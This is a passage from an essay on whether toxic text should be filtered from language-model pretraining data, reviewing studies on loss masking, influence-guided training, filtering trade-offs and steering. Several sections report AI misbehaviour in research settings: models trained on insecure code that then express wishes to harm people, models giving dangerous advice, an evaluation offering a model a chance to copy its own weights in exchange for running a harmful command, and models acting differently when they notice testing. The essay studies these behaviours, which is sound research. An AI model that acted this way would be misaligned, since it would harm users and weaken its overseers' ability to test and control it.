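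Neither man needed to know about other people's vices to be tempted, since a warm bed was enough. In *God and the Problem of Evil*, Earp argues that the world contains more evil than soul-making requires. He gives the example of children in a playroom with a ball and a bat, who have plenty of chances to hurt each other, and to decide not to, without a parent poisoning their food. If temptation builds character, it can do so in children who have never read about cruelty or watched it. Anyone who thinks people need to observe vice or know about it would have to show that this improves them beyond what ordinary temptations already do.

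### Testing a model after training

It is hard to test people without also teaching them something. Ines's evening was both a test and an experience, and nobody can now find out what she would have been like without it. With a language model, a developer can separate the two. Training changes the model's internal numbers, but using the finished model does not, so the developer can ask it to write an insulting message about a colleague, or give it a chance to cheat on a task, without changing them. The developer can also copy the model exactly, test one copy and use the other. Like Ines and Clara, the copies have identical dispositions. The second copy is no worse for having missed the test, and what the first copy did is good evidence about the second.

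A developer who worries that a filtered model's good behaviour is untested should test it. The tests can include insults and dishonest offers even if the training data contained nothing like them. They cover only the situations that the testers thought of, and a model may behave differently if some detail reveals that it is being tested, but leaving toxic text in the training data would not remove these limits. If the filtered model fails, for example by treating a polite insult as a compliment, the developer has learned that it lacks something, but still has to find out whether toxic text is the best way to supply it.

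The claim that untested virtue deserves less credit gives a developer even less reason to keep text depicting vice. People who use a model need it to behave well, whether or not it deserves praise. Someone who regards the model as a moral agent might follow Hick and want it to earn its virtue. But Adam's reply to Eve, that trial will come unsought, still applies, because once the public can use a model, some people will flatter it, abuse it and ask it to help them commit fraud.

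The remaining claim is that exposure to vice produces virtue. This would be a reason to include vice in the training data only if it holds for the kind of exposure a model gets, which is learning to predict vicious text one token at a time.

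## Whether training on a text is like reading it

A reader can take in an insult on a page without saying it, and can disapprove of it at the same time. Pretraining works differently, because it only makes each token that actually came next more probable. Researchers call the quantity that this procedure reduces the loss. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, give the standard formula, which amounts to:

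L(θ) = Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. θ is all the model's adjustable internal numbers, and p is the probability that a model with those numbers gives to xᵢ after the earlier tokens. The natural logarithm of a probability is at most zero, so the minus sign makes each term zero or more. Σ adds the terms for every position in the text.

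Suppose a forum comment says "You're such an idiot", and "idiot" is a single token. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01 after the first three words, that position adds −log 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.10, the position adds only about 2.3. The model has improved by the only standard pretraining applies, because it is now ten times as likely to produce the insult in that place. The loss does not depend on whether the insult was deserved or whether anyone should have said it.

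If the next comment says "That was cruel", training with the same formula makes the model more likely to predict "cruel" after an insult. A model can therefore learn how people judge insults, but only as more text to predict, and only if the training data contains those judgements.

Yuan and colleagues point out that training uses each token twice, first as a target to predict and then as context for predicting later tokens. In ordinary pretraining, a model always learns both to predict a word such as "idiot", which is more like rehearsing it, and to use that word in predicting the reply, which is more like reading it.

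### Plato on playing a part

Plato drew a similar distinction between telling a story and acting it out. In Book III of the *Republic*, after deciding which stories the guardians may hear, Socrates asks how poets should tell them. A poet can narrate, saying in his own voice that an old priest prayed to Apollo, or he can imitate, speaking as if he were the priest. Tragedy and comedy consist entirely of imitation, while epic mixes imitation with narration.

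Socrates worries that imitation shapes the performer. He says imitations continued from youth "settle down into habits and (second) nature", affecting the body, speech and thought. The guardians may therefore play brave, sober and pious men, but not cowards who abuse each other and use foul language when drunk. He adds that they must still know about mad and bad people. A good man telling a story will gladly speak as a good character, but he will be embarrassed to speak as a base one, except in jest, and will mostly just report what that person said.

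By this standard, pretraining on the forum comment is imitation. The model learns to produce the insult as its speaker did, and to do the same for every other speaker in the collection. It resembles the performer in the same passage who will imitate anything, including thunder, trumpets and dogs. Socrates would honor this performer with myrrh and a crown of wool, but send him to another city.

The comparison with Plato is weaker in two respects. Plato is thinking of boys who play a few parts for years, one of which might become part of their character, whereas a model predicts an enormous number of speakers who contradict one another. What the model learns also depends on the context. Training on a narrator's sentence such as "He called her an idiot" makes the insult more probable after "He called her an", but has much less effect on how the model would continue a letter of condolence. However,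 Plato's good man is protected by despising the base character whose words he reports. The model lacks this protection because its training loss is calculated the same way for admired and despised speakers.

### Many characters and one assistant

Predicting what people say often requires some representation of who they are and what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, illustrate this with a story they gave a pretrained Claude model to continue. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. In the model's continuation, David puts his ambition first and writes a lukewarm reference. To continue the story well, the model had to represent what David wanted and what Linda didn't know, but it didn't have to treat anyone as David treats Linda.

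Marks and colleagues compare a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. The model may learn what bullies say from its pretraining text, but that doesn't determine whether the Assistant is a bully.

Some of their evidence comes from later training. Researchers trained models to write insecure computer code that users had not asked for, and found that the models also began to express a wish to harm people. Training on the same code no longer had this broad effect when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.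 Plato would forbid the play, but on their view he overlooks how much a performer's knowledge that it is a play affects what the performer learns.

A defender of exclusion can also use this account. Marks and colleagues describe a study of OpenAI's GPT-4o that found an internal feature, or pattern of activity, that grew stronger when narrow training had made the model misbehave broadly. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Villains in pretraining text may therefore do no harm at first but supply a character that careless post-training later brings out. Marks and colleagues are unsure, however, how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

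In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to misbehave in one context without misbehaving in others. They invented a token to name a "quarantine" mode, and further trained a pretrained model on documents describing AI systems that misbehave in this mode and behave well elsewhere. They then trained the model to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice while telling it in its instructions that it was in quarantine, and tested it without mentioning quarantine.

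On new requests for advice, the model gave risky answers 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model that had the same instructions but had never learned what quarantine meant. On six tests of other misconduct, the averages were 17% and 41%. Teaching the model that it was playing a part reduced the misconduct a good deal, but some remained, and there was more of it when the test instructions resembled those used in training. The benefit also did not reliably carry over to a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

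These results support Plato's worry more than the school play does. But O'Brien and colleagues trained the assistant's own answers, near the end of its training. An insult that a stranger wrote on a forum is much further from the assistant's conduct, so ordinary pretraining text could affect that conduct less.

### Letting a model read without rehearsing

Because each token has two roles, a developer can keep one and drop the other. Rathi and Radford compare two ways to filter tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. In loss masking, flagged tokens stay in the text as context, but the developer deletes their terms from the loss, so training never directly makes them more probable. In removal, the developer also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the original. In the forum example, a model trained with masking would learn to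 predict "That was cruel" after the insult without learning to predict the insult. With removal, it would learn to predict the same reply after a placeholder.

Rathi and Radford filtered medical content, which they used as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. After removal, their largest models needed about four times as much further training as after masking to match the unfiltered model on medical text. The masked model had apparently learned some medicine just by using the medical content as context. Removal also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions, though toxicity may work differently, as a later section explains.

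Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried masking on toxic text. They took OLMo 1B, a small open model whose developers had filtered its training text for toxicity, and repeated about the last four billion tokens of its pretraining, mixing in about 212 million tokens from Reddit discussions that had failed the filter. They trained one version of the model on all of this text in the ordinary way. For a second, they masked the loss on sentences that a classifier scored as possibly or definitely toxic. For a third, they went further and penalised the model for giving the definitely toxic words a high probability.

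Wang and colleagues measured recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. The masked and penalised versions both did better than the ordinarily trained version, and they produced less toxic text. Harmless Reddit sentences alone did not improve recognition, so the improvement seems to have come from the toxic sentences. The reason masking beat ordinary training at recognition is less clear. Perhaps a model that can't reduce its loss by predicting the insult relies more on using the insult to predict what follows.

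This is encouraging for anyone who wants a model to learn about vice without practising it, but the model was small and the toxic text was added only at the end of pretraining. The penalty also made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit comments, presumably because these share many words and habits of speech with the toxic ones.

A second experiment by Wang and colleagues, which doesn't involve toxicity, shows the separation more clearly. They trained models on facts about invented authors, with and without masking the authors' names. After ordinary training, the model used a name in 34% of its answers and got 28% of its answers completely right. After masking, it used a name in only 4% and got 21% completely right, compared with 3.5% for a model that wasn't trained on these authors. The masked model rarely produced the names but still learned most, though not all, of what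 the other model learned about the authors.

A masked text can still harm a model, however. Yuan and colleagues replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training collection with wrong ones and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted ordinary text. When the wrong tokens were plausible given the preceding text, they did more damage as context for later predictions than as targets the model was trained to predict. Masking the loss on these tokens repaired none of the damage, even though the researchers knew where every one was. Marking them in the model's input repaired about 40% of it.

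The experiment shows that context alone can change what a model learns. A defender of exclusion could say that the young are likewise harmed by listening to bad company, so forbidding them to join in doesn't help. But the experiment tested wrong words rather than insults, so it doesn't show that toxic context corrupts a model. In a further test by Yuan and colleagues, plausible words were worse as context than implausible ones only when they clashed with the text that followed. A real insult seldom clashes with what follows, because people answer it, laugh at it or walk away.

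### Training against the words that promote toxicity

A classifier flags text that looks toxic, but that may not be the text that makes a model write toxically. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) try to identify the text that does, using influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a piece of training text counted for slightly more. This avoids retraining the model once for every piece of text.

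Their first attempt shows why it is difficult to trace toxic output to particular documents. They scored whole documents for their influence on toxic output, deleted the highest-scoring ones and retrained a small model. Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by a third but made the model clearly less fluent. Many documents scored highly because of commas and words like "the", which help a model write any kind of text.

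IF-Guide therefore works as follows:

1. It estimates how much each training token promotes a set of toxic continuations, and subtracts how much the token promotes harmless ones.
2. It ranks documents by how many high-scoring tokens they contain and how high the scores are.
3. Working down this ranking, it selects the high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all the tokens in the collection.
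4. It trains a new model on the full text, but reverses the sign of the loss for the selected tokens.

In the earlier example, raising the probability of "idiot" from 0.01 to 0.10 lowered the loss by about 2.3. With the sign reversed, the same change raises the loss by the same amount, so training lowers the probability. The word remains in the text as context for everything after it.

Coalson and colleagues trained four models of up to about a billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on a billion tokens of web text. They gave each model thousands of prompts and generated 25 short continuations of each prompt. After ordinary training, one of the billion-parameter models, Pythia-1B, produced at least one toxic continuation for 59% of the prompts. The figure was 36% when the researchers replaced toxic documents with clean text before training, and 6.5% when they used IF-Guide. IF-Guide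 also made the model somewhat less fluent, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 51% to 46%.

The classifier that scored these continuations was also used to choose the toxic examples for tracing influence, which may make the method look more effective than it is. With a different classifier, which detects implicit insults and stereotypes, the drop was smaller, from 56% to 23%. That is still a large improvement and suggests that the method does more than suppress swear words.

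Coalson and colleagues say that their IF-Guide model avoids toxic concepts entirely, but one of their tests makes this doubtful. They found a direction in the model's internal activity that separates toxic prompts from harmless ones. Pushing an ordinary model along its corresponding direction made its output more toxic. Pushing the IF-Guide model along this direction did nothing, but pushing it the opposite way made it produce toxic text for every prompt. Apparently the model could still write such text and had learned to suppress it. If so, it is more like an adult who has learned not to use insults than a child who has never heard one. Their main experiments measured only what the models wrote, so they don't show whether IF-Guide helps or harms a model's ability to recognize toxic text.

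### Which kinds of acquaintance a model gets

These methods correspond only roughly to the kinds of acquaintance a person can have with vice:

| Method | What training does with a toxic passage | Nearest kind of acquaintance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | Uses it as context and makes its words more probable | Observing vice, and something close to practising it |
| Loss masking | Uses it as context only | Observing vice |
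| Penalising selected words | Uses them as context and makes them less probable | Observing vice, with training against practising it |
| Removal | Leaves a placeholder or nothing | None, from that passage |

Knowing about vice doesn't appear in the table because it depends mostly on the other texts in the collection. A model that has never processed an insult could still learn from an encyclopaedia that people insult each other and why it hurts. A model trained on a lot of abuse without commentary would have many examples but few explanations.

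The description "something close to practising it" also needs qualification. Aristotle's builders become good or bad by building actual houses, and a person who practises cruelty hurts somebody, but a model that learns to predict a cruel comment has not hurt or addressed anyone. Plato's category of imitation fits better, because a boy who plays a drunkard rehearses how drunkards talk without being drunk.

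### Whether a model can be tempted

Temptation has no clear counterpart in pretraining. A tempted person wants something, as Ines wanted the supplier's money, and has a reason not to take it. A model trained on a passage about bribery isn't offered anything. The loss is only the number that the training procedure uses to adjust the model, so a lower loss isn't something the model might want.

When a model gives an insult a fairly high probability but produces a different word, that doesn't show that it was tempted and resisted. A program usually picks the word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Similarly, if a man insulted people whenever a ten-sided die came up 1, we wouldn't say he had resisted temptation when it came up another number.

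Post-training may produce something closer to wanting. Marks and colleagues describe a test in which a user tells the model that a coin flip will decide its task. If the coin lands heads, the model will get a harmless sum about dice, and if tails, it will have to write a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stops before revealing the result, and the model has to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, it leaned towards the result that led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model Anthropic made it from typically gave each result about an even chance.

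This is one test of one pair of models, and a tendency to favour some tasks may involve no feeling. But the result suggests that the model had no such preferences, or at least none with a consistent direction, while it was learning from web text. Milton's argument depends on the reader already having passions when he opens the book. A pretrained model can represent David's temptation to betray Linda, and so know about temptation, without being tempted to do anything itself.

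An offer made to a finished assistant is a closer counterpart. In one test that O'Brien and colleagues used, the model has a customer-service job and is offered a chance to copy its own internal numbers to another computer in exchange for running a harmful database command. This seems similar to Plato's proposal to test future rulers with pleasures and fears, as gold is tested in fire. But pleasure tests a ruler only because he is attracted to it. If a model has no wish to be copied, refusing the offer shows that it behaves safely in that situation, not that it has overcome a temptation. A developer who still wanted to put a model through trials would have to do so after pretraining, when any filtering of the pretraining data would already be complete.

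## Whether filtered models recognise toxicity less well

The claim that filtering makes models worse at recognising toxicity comes mainly from Longpre and colleagues, who released their experiments in 2023 and published them in 2024. They pretrained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, and varied the age, sources, quality and toxicity of the training text.

They varied toxicity by filtering C4 and the Pile with Perspective at five thresholds, and also with the word list Google had used for T5. On C4 they added an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06) and so raises the share of toxic text.

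After pretraining, the researchers trained and tested each model on labelled examples from three collections: Social Bias Frames, which covers offensive stereotypes; ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of implicit hate; and DynaHate, whose examples people wrote over several rounds to fool a classifier. They used DynaHate's third and fourth rounds as separate tests, which made four tests in all.

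Each test score is the percentage chance that the model rates a randomly chosen toxic text as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would score 50 and a perfect model 100. The table gives the results for C4 as average percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4.

| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic text removed) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
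| None | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Threshold 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Word list | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Stricter filtering made models worse at recognising toxicity, but it reduced toxic generation much more. When Longpre and colleagues gave the most heavily filtered model toxic prompts and generated 25 continuations of each, at least one continuation was still toxic for 55% of the prompts, compared with 84.6% for the unfiltered model.

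They conclude that pretraining should aim to make models good at identifying toxicity, since developers can curb toxic output afterwards in other ways. They recommend the inverse filter for models built mainly to detect toxicity. For a general assistant, the advice depends on how well the later methods curb toxic output. If those methods worked badly, many developers would accept a 1.8% lower identification score for a 35% fall in toxic generation.

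### Where the 5.2% comes from

The largest loss, 5.2%, is an average of the relative falls on the four tests:

| Test | All of C4 | Threshold 0.3 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames | 91.2 | 89.4 | 1.8 / 91.2 = 2.0% |
| ToxiGen | 91.1 | 90.2 | 0.9 / 91.1 = 1.0% |
| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.0 | 82.1 | 6.9 / 89.0 = 7.8% |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 84.2 | 75.6 | 8.6 / 84.2 = 10.2% |

The four drops add up to about 20.9, an average of 5.2. The two DynaHate tests account for about 18.0, or 86%, of the total. The filtered model was therefore nearly as good as the unfiltered one on the other two tests, but much worse on the DynaHate examples, which people had written to fool a classifier. That is a serious weakness in a content moderator, because people trying to get abuse past one write in much the same way.

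The percentages also understate the loss, because the scores start close to their maximum. On the fourth round of DynaHate, the unfiltered model put 15.8% of pairs in the wrong order and the filtered model 24.4%, which is about 54% more mistakes. Averaged over the four tests, mistakes rose by about 41% at a threshold of 0.3 and by about 14% at 0.5.

Performance fell least on ToxiGen, even though implicit hate is hard to spot. Perspective misses most of the hate in ToxiGen, so training data filtered with it probably still contains plenty of implicit hate for a model to learn from. This may explain the smaller drop.

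### Lost toxicity or lost text

A threshold of 0.3 deletes 39% of C4, so a model trained on the rest may identify toxicity less well simply because it learned from less varied text. Longpre and colleagues trained the models for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones did not get less training.

Their experiments with quality filters show that removing text need not harm identification. These filters use a classifier to select text resembling Wikipedia and books. The strictest setting removed 54% of C4, yet identification improved by 1.8% and toxic generation rose by 9.6%. However, quality filters also remove a lot of spam and repetition, which could have helped identification more than shrinking the collection harmed it.

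Longpre and colleagues made a closer comparison by removing one kind of source at a time from the Pile. Removing code and mathematics cut the Pile by 19% and improved toxicity identification by 0.2%. Filtering at a toxicity threshold of 0.5 also removed 19%, but identification fell by 1.6%. This supports the view that what a filter removes matters more than how much it removes. However, code contains hardly any conversation, so removing it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the same amount of harmless conversation.

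The effect of removing books suggests that harmless text about people may also help models recognise toxicity. Books made up only 7% of the Pile, but toxicity identification fell by 1.3% without them. It fell by 1.0% when a filter with a toxicity threshold of 0.7 removed 9% of the data. Books had the highest toxicity scores of any source, so losing their insults may explain the drop. But a novel in which a man humiliates his wife at dinner also describes the guests' embarrassment and the silence on the drive home. A model might learn a good deal about cruelty from those descriptions, and a filter that deletes whole documents removes them along with the insults.

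The best control would be to delete an equal amount of harmless text of the same kind. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes such a test on small models. Deleting the toxic sentences, 3.39% of the total, reduced the models' bias and slightly harmed their general performance. Deleting as many non-toxic sentences harmed performance equally without reducing bias as much. Some of the general performance loss from filtering therefore comes from having less text. However, the researchers measured bias rather than toxicity identification, so their test doesn't show how much of Longpre and colleagues' result is also due to having less text.

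Longpre and colleagues' filtered models also became worse at answering questions unrelated to toxicity, by about 2% at the moderate threshold of 0.5 and 2.7% at the strict threshold of 0.3. At the moderate threshold, toxicity identification fell no more than question answering did, so the filter may have made the model slightly worse at everything. At the strict threshold, identification fell about twice as much as question answering. The two kinds of score work differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that it is mainly heavy filtering that specifically harms the ability to recognise toxicity.

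### How firm the result is

Pretraining is expensive, so Longpre and colleagues ran "single shot" experiments, which they list among the study's limitations. They report scores for unfiltered C4 twice, once beside the toxicity filters and once beside the quality filters, and the differences give some idea of how much scores vary by chance. The two scores on Social Bias Frames are 91.2 and 93.1, a larger gap than the fall on the same test at the strictest toxicity threshold. But the average over all four tests differs by only about 0.1 of a point.

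The general trend is more convincing than any single figure. In both C4 and the Pile, average identification got worse at each stricter threshold, which is unlikely to be chance. The size of the largest loss is less certain. At a threshold of 0.3, the filter deleted 40% of the Pile, almost the same share as of C4, but identification fell by only 2.7%. The often-quoted 5.2% loss depends on one model that did unusually badly on DynaHate.

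The strongest evidence for the exposure side is that filtered models still recognised toxicity less well after training on labelled abuse. Each model trained for 10,000 steps of 128 examples, or 1.28 million examples counting repeats. Plato expected his easily deceived innocents to catch up through late study, but these models did not fully catch up. However, they saw a limited set of examples many times, whereas Plato's judge observes new cases for years. Training on more, and more varied, examples might have closed the gap.

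### Meta's decision not to filter further

According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta chose not to filter Llama 2's pretraining data further because it wanted the models to be usable for more tasks, such as hate speech classification, and to avoid accidentally erasing demographic groups from the data. The paper adds that less filtered models need fewer examples in safety training, a claim the next section discusses.

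The worry about erasure has some support. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention an earlier analysis in which C4's filtering was associated with fewer terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. Such a loss could also make models worse at recognising toxicity. To tell a slur from a self-description, a model needs examples of people using words like "gay" and "lesbian" harmlessly, and a crude filter deletes many of them.

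There was little toxic text to remove, by Meta's own measure. A version of the HateBERT classifier gave about 0.2% of documents a score of 0.5 or more, whereas Perspective scores about 24% of C4 above 0.5. These figures come from different classifiers, so they are not directly comparable. Meta also averaged the scores of all the lines in a document, so one vicious paragraph on a long page would barely raise the page's score.

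Before safety training, the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 produced toxic text in about 26% and 25% of their responses to ToxiGen prompts, compared with 23% for Falcon 40B, a rival model. Meta speculates that Llama 2 did no better than its rivals because the company had avoided aggressive filtering. Finding out how that decision affected hate speech classification would require comparing Llama 2 with an otherwise identical model trained on filtered data.

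Other developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content and then using separate safety training.

### Whether the gap would close in larger models

No one seems to have directly repeated Longpre and colleagues' experiment on much larger models. An exact repeat would be difficult because they could not release their models or code, and Perspective is about to close. Their result is consistent with *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which reports that toxicity is easier to detect from a model's internal activity when its pretraining included toxic text.

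By contrast, models pretrained on data with the medical content filtered out could still recognise medical text, although they had little medical knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The filtered models did only slightly worse than unfiltered ones, and the gap shrank as the models grew to 1.8 billion parameters.

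Rathi and Radford argue that this is compatible with Longpre and colleagues' findings. A filtered model can recognise a medical term because the word is rare in its training data. Toxicity is harder to recognise this way, because people make insults out of ordinary words. The training data will include "animals" and "vermin" in articles about farming, but lack examples of people applying those words to their neighbours.

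A further test supports this explanation. When Rathi and Radford had filtered models distinguish between two kinds of medical text, neurology and infectious disease, the models did struggle. Telling a hateful sentence from a harmless one with nearly the same words seems more like this second task. If so, making a filtered model larger might not be enough for it to do well on examples like those in DynaHate, though tests on medical text can't settle that.

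### Filtering when computing power is plentiful

Developers also filter because they think bad text wastes training. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether this remains true when there is plenty of computing power. They measured the value of a collection D by the lowest loss that any model could reach with it:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

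Researchers trained models on samples of Common Crawl, the web archive from which C4 comes, and on filtered versions of the same samples. On a sample of 670 million tokens, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted ordinary text better when trained on the whole sample than on any of five filtered versions. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filters, and seemed likely to keep doing so however long it trained.

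They explain the difference with a simplified model. Suppose the text contains ρ separate patterns and the model has room for r of them. If σⱼ measures how much the j-th most important pattern matters, the model's avoidable error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ρ

A small model has to leave some patterns out, so it can learn junk in place of something useful. Once r is at least ρ, the sum has no terms left and the junk does no harm. This assumes the model can tell the kinds of text apart. Mohri and colleagues expect real damage from false statements that look just like true ones, for example if many pages name Copenhagen as the capital of France.

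They predict that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl would work better without filtering once it used about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They estimate that the largest current training runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 2,000 times fewer, so filtering still saves developers computing power.

None of their filters targeted toxicity, and they did not test whether models could identify it. Their result is relevant mainly to how much harm losing text does to a model. If developers run short of text before they run short of computing power, deleting a quarter of a collection will do more harm. Their result is also a reason for caution about the quality filter that improved identification. Each of Longpre and colleagues' larger models took about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The largest runs take some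 300,000 times as many, and a filter that helps at the smaller scale may not help at a much larger one.

The result also does not show that toxic text is harmless. A large model may have the capacity to learn abuse without getting worse at anything else, but it will still have learned to produce abuse.

### How developers train moderation models

Developers of moderation models usually start with a general model and train it on labelled examples. *TRACE* (2026) describes several such models. Alibaba built Qwen3Guard from its Qwen3 models with 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, started from Qwen2.5 and used 1.91 million pairs of prompts and responses. Longpre and colleagues' models processed about as many examples in each training run, but only by repeating them, so their result doesn't show that a gap between filtered and unfiltered models would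 remain after training on this many different examples.

A detector can also learn from a written rule. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that read a user's policy and reason about whether a text breaks it. Applying a policy is closer to knowing about vice than to observing it, although the models may have processed much abuse in pretraining. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI admits that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks, so detectors seem to learn something from examples that a rule leaves out.

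Some developers deliberately expose a detector to more abuse. HateBERT, one of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues examined, is an existing language model trained further on posts from Reddit communities that the site had banned. Yet it often flagged the harmless queer slang in *SLAyiNG*, much like Plato's cunning man, who is suspicious at the wrong times. Its later training on labelled examples may have caused this, but heavy exposure to abuse did not teach it to recognise innocent uses of the same words.

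*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes a detector that learns to reconstruct the text it is judging, instead of learning only to output a label. Compared with detectors trained in the usual way, it had the best average rank across seven safety tests and less often flagged harmless prompts that looked unsafe. Learning to produce unsafe text may therefore help a model recognise it. The ability to produce such text would be worrying in an assistant, but is less so in a detector, which is only used to classify text.

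A developer can therefore avoid part of the trade-off by training one model on filtered data to talk to users and another on plenty of abusive text to check what users write. This works well for removing abusive posts from a forum. It helps less when a user asks an assistant whether an email from her manager is a joke or a threat, because the assistant itself has to understand the email well enough to explain it.

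## Whether models that have seen toxic text are easier to correct

If Meta is right that less filtered models need fewer examples in safety training, a filtered model may start out better behaved but be harder to improve, and an unfiltered one might overtake it.

Something similar can happen with children. A mother can tell a boy to stop using rude words if he knows which words are rude. Otherwise he may keep offending people by accident, and she has to correct him one word at a time. Rathi and Radford mention a similar intuition, that teaching a model bad material and then how to respond to it should work better than leaving the material out. They cite *Filtering vs finetuning* (Wu, 2021), a blog post about training an anti-racist language model.

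To test the idea, researchers need to take models that differ only in how much toxic text they were trained on and correct them all in the same way. Kenneth Li and three colleagues at Harvard tried this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*.

### Why a rare concept may be hard to suppress

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in this space. If researchers can find the direction for toxicity, they can use a technique called steering, which pushes the numbers the opposite way while the model writes.

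A model has more concepts than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and pushing against one concept also disturbs others that lie close to it. Li and colleagues measure this with what they call the entanglement of a concept i:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of concept i, and vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. The formula drops the minus sign because opposite concepts interfere too. For example, if formality pointed exactly away from rudeness, steering a model away from rudeness would make it write formally to everyone.

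Suppose a model has to fit three concepts into a plane. If it spreads them evenly, each has an entanglement of 0.5. Placing two of them 10 degrees apart and the third 85 degrees from the nearer one lowers the third's entanglement to 0.09 but raises that of the other two to 0.98.

Li and colleagues suspected that concepts common in the training data are less entangled with other concepts. They tested this on tiny models with four dimensions, trained on sequences from three simple generators. Each generator cycled through the same four symbols in a different way, giving the models twelve patterns to represent. With N patterns in M dimensions, at least one pattern must have an entanglement of √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)) or more, which here is 0.43. The researchers then varied how much of the data came from one generator. When it supplied little, its patterns were more entangled than the rest. As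 it supplied more, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other patterns, about 0.8.

By analogy, a model that has rarely processed abuse might represent it in nearly the same direction as something more common, such as slang or anger. Steering the model away from abuse would then also impair its use of slang. More abuse in the training data would help separate the two directions. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) gives some independent support. It finds that a model is more likely to represent a relation, such as the one between France and Paris, as a simple direction if the two names often appear together in pretraining data. But this result is a correlation, and it concerns facts rather than abuse.

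### Adding 4chan to ordinary web text

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of OLMo 1B on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept this text constant and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture.

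The models trained on more 4chan text were better at classifying texts as toxic or harmless, as one would expect from Longpre and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to make this distinction from the activity of each of the models' 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. On average, these classifiers were only about one percentage point more accurate for the 25% model than for the model trained on C4 alone. But the 25% model had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which matters because the researchers steered only 30 heads.

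They then tried to make the models less toxic using a prompt that asked for respectful and unbiased text, steering at three strengths, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the other. The table compares the C4 model with the one that had 10% 4chan text. Perspective scored the models' responses to 3,000 prompts from each of two collections on a scale from 0 to 100.

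| Correction | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | Real Toxicity Prompts, C4 only | Real Toxicity Prompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
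| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Without correction, the model trained on 4chan text was clearly more toxic than the C4 model, but after every kind of correction it was less toxic than the C4 model corrected the same way. The difference was small after supervised fine-tuning and large after DPO or steering.

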